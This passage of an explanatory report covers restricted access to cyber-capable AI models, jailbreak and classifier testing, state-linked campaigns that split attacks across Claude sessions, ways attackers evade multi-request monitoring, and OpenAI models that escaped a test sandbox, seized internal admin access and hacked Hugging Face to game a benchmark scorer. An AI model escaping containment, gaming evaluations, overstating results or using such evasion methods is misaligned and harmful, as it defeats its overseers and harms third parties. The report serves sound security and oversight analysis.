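But wider access would not help much if nobody had time to fix the flaws. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of mostly useless AI-generated fixes when OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'*. The initiative pairs maintainers with security engineers who check the findings first. By October, some maintainers had stopped accepting AI-generated reports, according to 24-ore's *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit e programeve*. Many of the reports described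 real flaws, but maintainers had to work out which ones mattered. By then, Patch the Planet had produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458 (69%), by OpenAI's count.

### The argument for keeping access limited

Every additional user adds another account that someone could steal or obtain under false pretences. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being stolen or fraudulently obtained. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 3% with 30 accounts and more than 99% with 5,000. OpenAI says thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, so it should probably expect some misuse.

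That supports having different tiers. A photo of a driving licence might be an adequate check for Blue, where the model still refuses nearly all advanced attack requests, but it would be a weak one for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI initially gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over several weeks, so that OpenAI had time to notice problems while there were few users.

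Insiders are harder to stop than thieves because an employee of an approved security firm has a real identity, a hardware key and access to the approved network. If that employee decided to rob Marlow Freight, OpenAI would have to recognise the attack from the activity itself, which may look much like the firm's usual work. The firm could help by requiring a second person to approve each new target.

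OpenAI also reports more attempts to misuse its models and to distil them, which means training another model on their answers. OpenAI can close a stolen account, but it could not monitor a distilled copy or stop its owner from using it. An attacker would get more useful training data from a cyber model that answers 95% of advanced requests than from one that refuses nearly all of them.

The benefit of restricting access may not last long. In July, ENISA (2026) expected that open-weight models might match the frontier models available then within 9 to 12 months. If GPT-6 Cyber had the same lead, attackers could download a comparable model between August and November 2027. Defenders would need to find the most dangerous flaws and install the fixes before then. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on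 fixes for others.

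## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models: similar capability, different restrictions

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to only about 50 organisations. Two months later, it released a successor in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, but a weaker model answers most of the security requests it receives. Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, and only approved customers can use it.

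### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, not a specialised hacking tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic gives three examples:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it.
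- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, used together, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also completed AISI's range in three of ten runs. That was better evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack, because finding and exploiting flaws is only part of an intrusion.

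Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, perhaps including some that would not release their models safely. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block Mythos Preview's most dangerous answers. It therefore gave the model, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that could fix widely used software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

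In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications companies among them, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA also received access. Anthropic did not have organisations like Marlow Freight in mind, but Marlow would benefit if Microsoft fixed a flaw in software on Marlow's laptops.

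### Could training remove the skill?

Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview. That model was apparently Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model covered by Anthropic's original access programme for security professionals. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests.

A developer could try to train a model to be worse at hacking but still good at programming, instead of blocking requests. If this worked, it would limit even an attacker who got past every classifier.

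Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview's hacking skill suggests that this would be difficult. The company attributes the skill to the model's strong coding and reasoning, which are also what most customers pay for. Training that weakened the hacking skill might also weaken coding and reasoning, and later improvements in coding might bring the hacking skill back. General ability can produce specialised skills in biology too. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models, without explicit training for the task, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell.

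The Opus models' scores don't establish whether Anthropic reduced their cyber capability. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.8 scored 40% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 69%, but Opus 4.8 may be a weaker model overall. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described Opus 5.5 as "our most capable cyber model yet", so any reduction in an earlier Opus model did not keep the later ones weak.

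A better test would compare two versions of one model, only one of which had received the special training. Evaluators would turn the classifiers off and test both versions on hacking and ordinary programming. They would also need to check whether a little further training restored any lost hacking skill.

### One model in two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. The system card also describes a safeguard against using Fable to develop other frontier language models. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user receives a notice.

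The cyber classifiers cover exploits and other parts of an attack, including reconnaissance and lateral movement, so Fable might not answer a request to find a route from a booking clerk's laptop to the payroll server.

OpenAI rerouted GPT-5.3-Codex users because of patterns in their activity, but Anthropic switches models as soon as a classifier flags a request. Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, almost twice the score of Opus 4.8, which also has its own cyber safeguards.

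Anthropic lifted Mythos 5's cyber safeguards for Project Glasswing members but kept its biology safeguards, and planned a separate programme for biologists. It also required all traffic on both models to be retained for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that are visible only across many requests.

### What the classifier tests showed

Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with Fable set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Fable made no progress on any task. This shows that the classifiers recognised direct requests for an attack, but the testers did not try to disguise the requests. Customers might still have made progress, because Opus 4.8 would have answered their flagged requests.

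Other testers did try to evade the safeguards. An outside partner sent single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, some of them with one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none of them. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for its safety reasoner at a rate that would have produced about four in that time. The comparison favours Anthropic, but the two groups may have differed in skill and faced different tasks.

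Outside red-teaming organisations also found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it could detect attackers before they did much damage.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared and returned

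Anthropic suspended both models soon after launch, and they were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the US government had imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique. Despite the earlier testing, someone had found the technique and the government had acted on it within about three weeks of the launch. This does not necessarily contradict the bug bounty result, because a jailbreak can be dangerous without working on every kind of request.

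Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That is a large improvement against one method, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks others, and an attacker who kept trying might still get through.

The suspension also covered Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. Defenders who had built the model into their work lost access because of a jailbreak, even though Mythos customers had little need for one.

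### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. If sessions were independent, someone with 20 sessions in a month would have up to a 64% chance of seeing at least one switch. Programmers may see more switches because their work looks more like hacking than other users' work does.

After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it had become less intelligent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) writes that an outside benchmarking firm found the model itself unchanged, but a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

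Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again as one model with different safeguards. It reported that the model had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. According to paddo, Anthropic's figures showed Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

According to the same post, every successful attack in the system card's tests ran on the weaker fallback model. The combined system is therefore only as secure as that model's protections.

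Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks cannot confirm this, because it could result from the classifiers raising fewer false alarms or missing more attacks.

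The underlying model had also improved. Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. The models may have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training, so Mozilla's experience is more persuasive evidence of improvement. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws in Firefox, even though the flaws that earlier Claude models had left were fewer and subtler.

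### The Cyber Verification Program

In mid-April, Anthropic began a separate access scheme, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which originally reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted professionals. Cycode, a security company that joined the programme, says it could allow dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not activities with little defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic approved that afternoon.

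On 6 October, Anthropic combined the CVP with Project Glasswing. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, and an update to the Project Glasswing page confirmed that existing members would move to the highest. They did not have to reapply, and the terms of their access to models they already used did not change.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
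|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development as well | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

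Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide says that the cyber safeguards depend on the customer's tier and that the biology safeguards still apply in every tier. All three tiers include Mythos, so the model's name no longer indicates how much it will do. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) instead says that Mythos 5.2 lacks Fable's cyber and biology safeguards.

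Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how much the tiers affect performance on long attacks. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 five times on each of the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, the multi-stage attack test on which GPT-5.3-Codex had scored zero.

| Access | Runs that met a block | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
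| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The model's skill was the same in each set of runs, so the safeguards account for nearly all of the difference between 0% and 68%. The four successes under Defense Access matter because this tier doesn't permit simulated attacks. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone with a Defense account who made ten attempts would have a 57% chance of completing at least one attack. Anthropic also monitors these accounts and might notice the other attempts.

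The tester at Marlow Freight would need Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for. A testing firm can qualify with evidence such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. It must also get separate approval to work for clients, who receive finished reports but cannot prompt the model.

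Like OpenAI's checks, Anthropic's don't confirm that Marlow Freight hired the firm. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it relies on the applicant's word. For Marlow Freight's own staff, Defense Access would be easier to get, but even a two-day review could be too slow during an intrusion.

With fewer blocks, the model's own behaviour also matters more. Anthropic weakened a sandbox and gave its models tasks that mostly required escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement may be smaller in real work, since Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was in a test than other recent Claude models did.

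### Did withholding Mythos buy defenders time?

Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Project Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had received a high or critical severity rating. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times greater, because its data came from a limited number of partners. But partners who had found many vulnerabilities may have been more willing to share their results, so multiplying those results could exaggerate the total.

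Fixing the flaws took longer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released by October, based on data from 33 organisations. That is about 7% of the number of vulnerabilities, although one patch can fix several flaws and the count may omit some fixes. Anthropic had already said in May, in its first update on the project, that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the limit on progress. Longer restricted access would have helped only if defenders used the time to install fixes.

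The length of the window depends on the attacker. OpenAI's generally available GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones within weeks of Mythos Preview, and AISI found a universal jailbreak for it after six hours. Anthropic may therefore have gained very little time against a skilled attacker with an account. ENISA's July forecast for open-weight models suggests that criminals who need a model they can download and run without monitoring will probably have to wait longer. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, 2026).

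### Did it give a few firms an unfair advantage?

Critics object that Anthropic chose who could defend themselves with its best model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new competitive advantage in the security industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A small company competing with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks lacked a tool its larger rivals had received at launch. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says the gap between cybersecurity's haves and have-nots widened, partly because of the cost of using Mythos.

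Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks thought the restricted programme was also too small to help the wider industry. "When only 200 organizations have a capability, it barely moves the needle", he said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). He understates the benefit, because the programme's members maintain software that millions of other organisations use. But a flaw in Marlow Freight's own booking system, or a badly configured administrator account, would remain until someone examined the company's network.

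Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos through a product called Claude Security, which does not give them direct access to the model. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. This suits companies that want to fix their software, but not testers who have to prove that an attack would work.

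Withholding Mythos Preview was reasonable in April, when Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards and its partners could fix software that almost everyone used. Keeping access that narrow became harder to justify as rivals caught up and Anthropic developed a way to vary the restrictions by customer. The October tiers resolve much of this problem for ordinary defensive work. At the highest tier, however, Anthropic reviews each new applicant with the US government and considers whether another government could force the applicant to hand over its access. A European power company that wanted the fewest restrictions when testing its own grid would therefore depend on decisions made in the United States.

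## Attacks split into harmless-looking requests

A monitor that judges one message at a time, as the GPT-5.3-Codex safety reasoner does, has little evidence to judge by when an attacker splits an attack into small requests. The attacker could ask a model to list the machines on a network, find out which accounts can open a folder, check whether a password still works and write a script that copies a database to another server. An administrator at Marlow Freight might ask for any of these as part of routine work.

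A long attack has more routine steps than a short one. The attacker can send each request in a new session, where neither the model nor the monitor has a record of the earlier requests.

But a long attack leaves more evidence for anyone who can link its requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a given account sends only requests of a kind that attackers send 1.3 times as often as other users do. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 0.013%. After 40, if each is independent evidence, it is about 78%. If the attacker instead splits the 40 requests evenly across four accounts and nobody links the accounts, the chance for each one is only about 0.14%.

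This calculation likely overstates how well the monitor can do, because a hired security tester's requests may look exactly like an attacker's. If they do, the monitor could tell the two apart no better with 40 requests than with one.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that relied on splitting the work into harmless-looking requests. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used the programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

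The group built a harness that divided each attack into technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might scan for weaknesses while another tested a stolen password. The harness kept track of the whole attack, so each copy received a job that looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences, a claim the tester at Marlow Freight could make truthfully.

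Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to an attack, whether to use stolen credentials to reach other machines, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit, using it and exploring the network behind it, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes choosing what to steal.

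Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says the sustained nature of the attack made detection possible, but not which signal revealed it or how long the group had been active. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any person could by hand. A more patient group could have slowed down to look more human, though it would have lost some of the benefit of using a model. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

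Some security researchers doubted this account. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders look for the same intruder). He also thought existing detection tools would probably catch the open-source software the group used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

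Beaumont's first criticism is fair, since outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure without more evidence. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. It sees only what happens on Claude, so it would see little of any work the operators did elsewhere, such as building the harness. The figure also measures the share of activity rather than difficulty. Choosing a target, for example, takes a moment but may decide whether the attack is worth anything.

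Anthropic's findings partly answer Tentler. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The group did not need an unusually reliable model because it could attack many targets at once, check the results and discard the failures.

### Roughly 50 organisations in 2026

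Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a later operation with a similar structure. It targeted roughly 50 organisations, including government agencies and companies in education, energy, healthcare and finance. The operators, whom Anthropic calls GTG-10007, spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates.

A lead agent divided the reconnaissance and the work after a break-in among many subagents running in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could continue an attack already under way. Some of the work continued while the operators were away. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule to collect mostly public material, such as military documents, and another set searched security products for unknown flaws.

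The group did less damage than the number of targets suggests. Anthropic describes three cases in which it reached data or internal systems. It took student records from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' details from a Southeast Asian government agency. The research into vulnerabilities may matter more in the long run. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new ones in network equipment in a month, though it is unclear how many were real.

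Anthropic thinks the methods of the 2025 campaign have since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download similar harnesses. Anthropic also separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. A classifier that looks for expert-level questions could therefore miss the most dangerous users, who may ask simple questions in a well-organised way.

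### Monitoring more than one message

Developers can respond by examining larger units of activity.

| Unit | What a monitor might notice | How an attacker might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | An open request for a harmful act | Split the job into smaller requests |
| Session | Ordinary steps that add up to an intrusion | Start a new session with saved notes |
| Account | Repeated work against the same target over several days | Use several accounts |
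| Organisation | Several accounts working together, or a stolen key that behaves unlike the staff | Use keys from several organisations, or several AI providers |

OpenAI made a related argument in July 2026 about models that misbehave on their own. It argued that a model working on a problem for a long time can learn the blind spots of the system that approves its actions and find a way around it. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI concluded developers should ask both whether an action is allowed and "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The same question applies when a human attacker directs the model.

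The purpose of an attack can be hard to infer from its early steps. The first ten steps of an intrusion at Marlow Freight may look like an inventory of the company's computers, and the attacker may have the payroll records by the time the purpose is clear.

A developer must also store longer sequences to examine them. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. The 30-day retention rule of June 2026 ended this for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. Each variation might look like an isolated request, but together they reveal the attacker's goal.

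Anthropic restricted its staff's access to the stored conversations and logged every access, but customers still objected. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they objected to Anthropic doing the review, not to review itself. Banks and law firms, for example, have rules about who may see confidential material, and their own staff already have clearance.

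### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which is meant to detect misuse while preserving zero data retention (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). EFS adds monitoring across many requests to the real-time safeguards.

Anthropic announced the system in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which says the system looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. The system also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

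If Marlow Freight were a large enough customer to use EFS, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. The system writes encrypted records of the firm's prompts, Claude's answers and possibly the model's reasoning to the firm's own cloud account, where they stay for 30 days. The firm controls the encryption keys and the rules for access.
2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs, periodically scans the records for patterns.
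3. If it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" that gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts, but not their text.
4. The firm's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for frontier models, told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company also receives an alert but cannot read the related data. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Anthropic sees monitoring metadata, and its employees do not review the conversations.

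It is less clear how the security team reads a flagged transcript. Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot directly read the stored records because the system keeps them in a protected format. The team may have to match the identifiers to the customer's own logs, and a customer with poor logs would then struggle to judge an alert.

### Stolen keys and dishonest customers

EFS seems best suited to cases where someone has stolen an honest company's key, which is a common problem. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, rotating between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. The owner's security team is well placed to notice such activity because it knows whether anyone in the company has a reason to probe a French retailer's network.

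The arrangement works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would receive the alert and could explain it away or change methods. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should exclude many criminals. It might still act on the metadata, but it could not read the transcripts to check the customer's explanation. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's own investigators analysed large amounts of data from GTG-1002's activity.

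An employee who misuses the company's account falls somewhere between these cases. The security team could catch the employee, unless the employee is on it.

Review may also be slow. Abdullahi advises companies to assign a team that can respond to a case within seven calendar days. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. To stop such an attack, a company would have to respond to alerts immediately or rely on the real-time safeguards to block it.

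### Customers and models with no stored data

EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it in September, so the company gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. For almost 12 weeks, these customers could use the models without Anthropic storing the data it had just called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. The company had a commercial reason to compromise. Metz quotes its earlier warning that the June policy could pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

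The June rule also covered only Mythos-class models, while all the cyber operations in the September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic kept data from many users of those models, but a business with zero data retention could keep using them on the old terms. If a thief stole that business's key, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to connect. The rule may still cover the right models for the future, since the Mythos class poses the greater risk and had been available for less than three of the nine months the report covers.

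EFS also doesn't cover some uses of Claude, including uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, according to Abdullahi. Long chains of actions are most likely to occur in agent sessions, though Anthropic may protect or monitor the excluded data separately.

OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention on its most advanced models too. Metz reports that the company is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its systems process them. Private inference would protect confidential work better than EFS, but any misuse monitoring would have to run inside the protected system.

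### Several accounts and several providers

An attacker who used keys from ten companies would leave a tenth of the evidence in each company's storage. In the earlier calculation, that would mean four requests per account instead of 40, and the chance that any one account was an attacker's would be about 0.03%. The companies hold their records under separate encryption keys, so Anthropic could connect the accounts only through metadata. Each company might also see too few odd requests to trigger an alert.

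Attackers can also divide the work among AI providers. The activist compared findings from different AI models, and another group in the September report stole several providers' keys from one vendor. Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners, but only after it has noticed something. An attacker could also run the most revealing steps on an open-weight model, which no provider monitors, and send only the routine ones to Claude.

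An attacker who spreads an attack across more accounts has to obtain those accounts and keep the harness's notes consistent across them, and each additional stolen key makes an owner more likely to notice. Monitoring whole organisations may therefore stop some groups even if it detects only part of an attack.

### The missing detection rates

Anthropic has not published a detection rate for EFS, so customers cannot tell how many split attacks it would catch, how quickly, or how many false alarms they would have to review. The threat reports do not provide these figures, because they describe only operations that Anthropic found. More cases in a report could reflect better detection or more attacks.

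The 30-day limit makes fast detection especially important. If an attacker explored a network in January and returned in March with saved notes, the system would already have deleted the January records. Anthropic could test its detection by having red-teamers run split attacks through ordinary accounts, some with long pauses, and could publish how far each attack got before the first alert.

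## The Hugging Face intrusion: an internal test with safeguards switched off

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had deliberately run the test without most of the safeguards it applies when customers use its models.

As in its other capability tests, OpenAI did not want refusals and classifiers to hide the models' ability. ExploitGym, the benchmark it was using, shows how much of that ability these safeguards can hide.

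### The ExploitGym benchmark

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws in widely used software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and 193 from the Linux kernel. Each task gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model has to develop them into a working exploit. The tester at Marlow Freight would face the same job if a colleague had already found the flaw in the file-sharing program.

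A model proves its exploit works by retrieving a hidden string, called a flag. A separate AI judge reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model used the assigned flaw or got in another way. Models had two hours per task, with the software's standard defences turned off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags retrieved | Solved with the assigned flaw | Still solved with defences on |
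|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The best model solved 17.5% of the tasks. The highest possible score is unknown because the researchers do not have a working exploit for every flaw, and some flaws may be impossible to exploit.

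The researchers obtained these scores through OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted-access programmes, with the production filters off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. The filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest the model never got past reconnaissance. An evaluator who relied on that result would have concluded that GPT-5.5 could not write exploits.

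Refusal training can also hide ability, though how much depends on the model. With the filters off, GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks, but at its usual success rate it would have solved only about two of them, so its refusals barely affected its score. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests even without the outer screening, so OpenAI could not have measured its full skill without weakening its refusals.

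### What OpenAI removed and what remained

Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, did most of the work. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described both models as running with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

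OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that accompanied it describe the other missing protections.

| Safeguard | In the July tests |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Reduced |
| Cyber classifiers | Off |
| Production system prompt, which tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm | Replaced by a simpler, generic one |
| Auto-review | Off |
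| Chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | Not running |

OpenAI also let some of the models reason for far longer than its customers' models can, to find the upper limit of the tested models' skill.

The sandbox was supposed to make up for the switched-off safeguards. It isolated each run and gave it no direct internet access, and OpenAI had tested it beforehand. The isolation failed, and the models reached Hugging Face's production systems and several accounts on other outside services.

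The models seem to have been trying to score better on the test. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another without permission. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes outside investigators who concluded that the models already knew how to produce the flags by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate.

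Their effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a model had obtained a flag. The missing check also made the test unreliable, since a correct flag no longer showed that a model could write the exploit. It might also explain why OpenAI reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, almost twice the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues found. If Wang and colleagues had counted every flag, their figure would have been 23.4%.

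### From the first warning to disclosure

The intrusion followed several warnings, and after two of them OpenAI's staff had to decide whether the tests should continue.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees instances of models reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious activity on the research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
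| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that models have taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Models reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Models compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity inside OpenAI |
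| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and stops the ExploitGym runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The decision of 27 June is understandable, because a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, and the staff had traced the alert to their own company's test. But the models had permission to attack only their assigned targets, and this activity was elsewhere on the research network. The staff who had seen models reach the internet in May could have told the on-call team that the problem was not new. OpenAI acknowledges that, even in July, the leaders handling the incident did not understand how significant the models' activity was.

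The restart on 7 July is harder to defend because OpenAI knew by then that models had taken over one of its internal services. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and removed the exposed credentials, but it ran the same kind of model on the same test, which still gave the model an incentive to look for another weakness. Models were on the internet again one day later.

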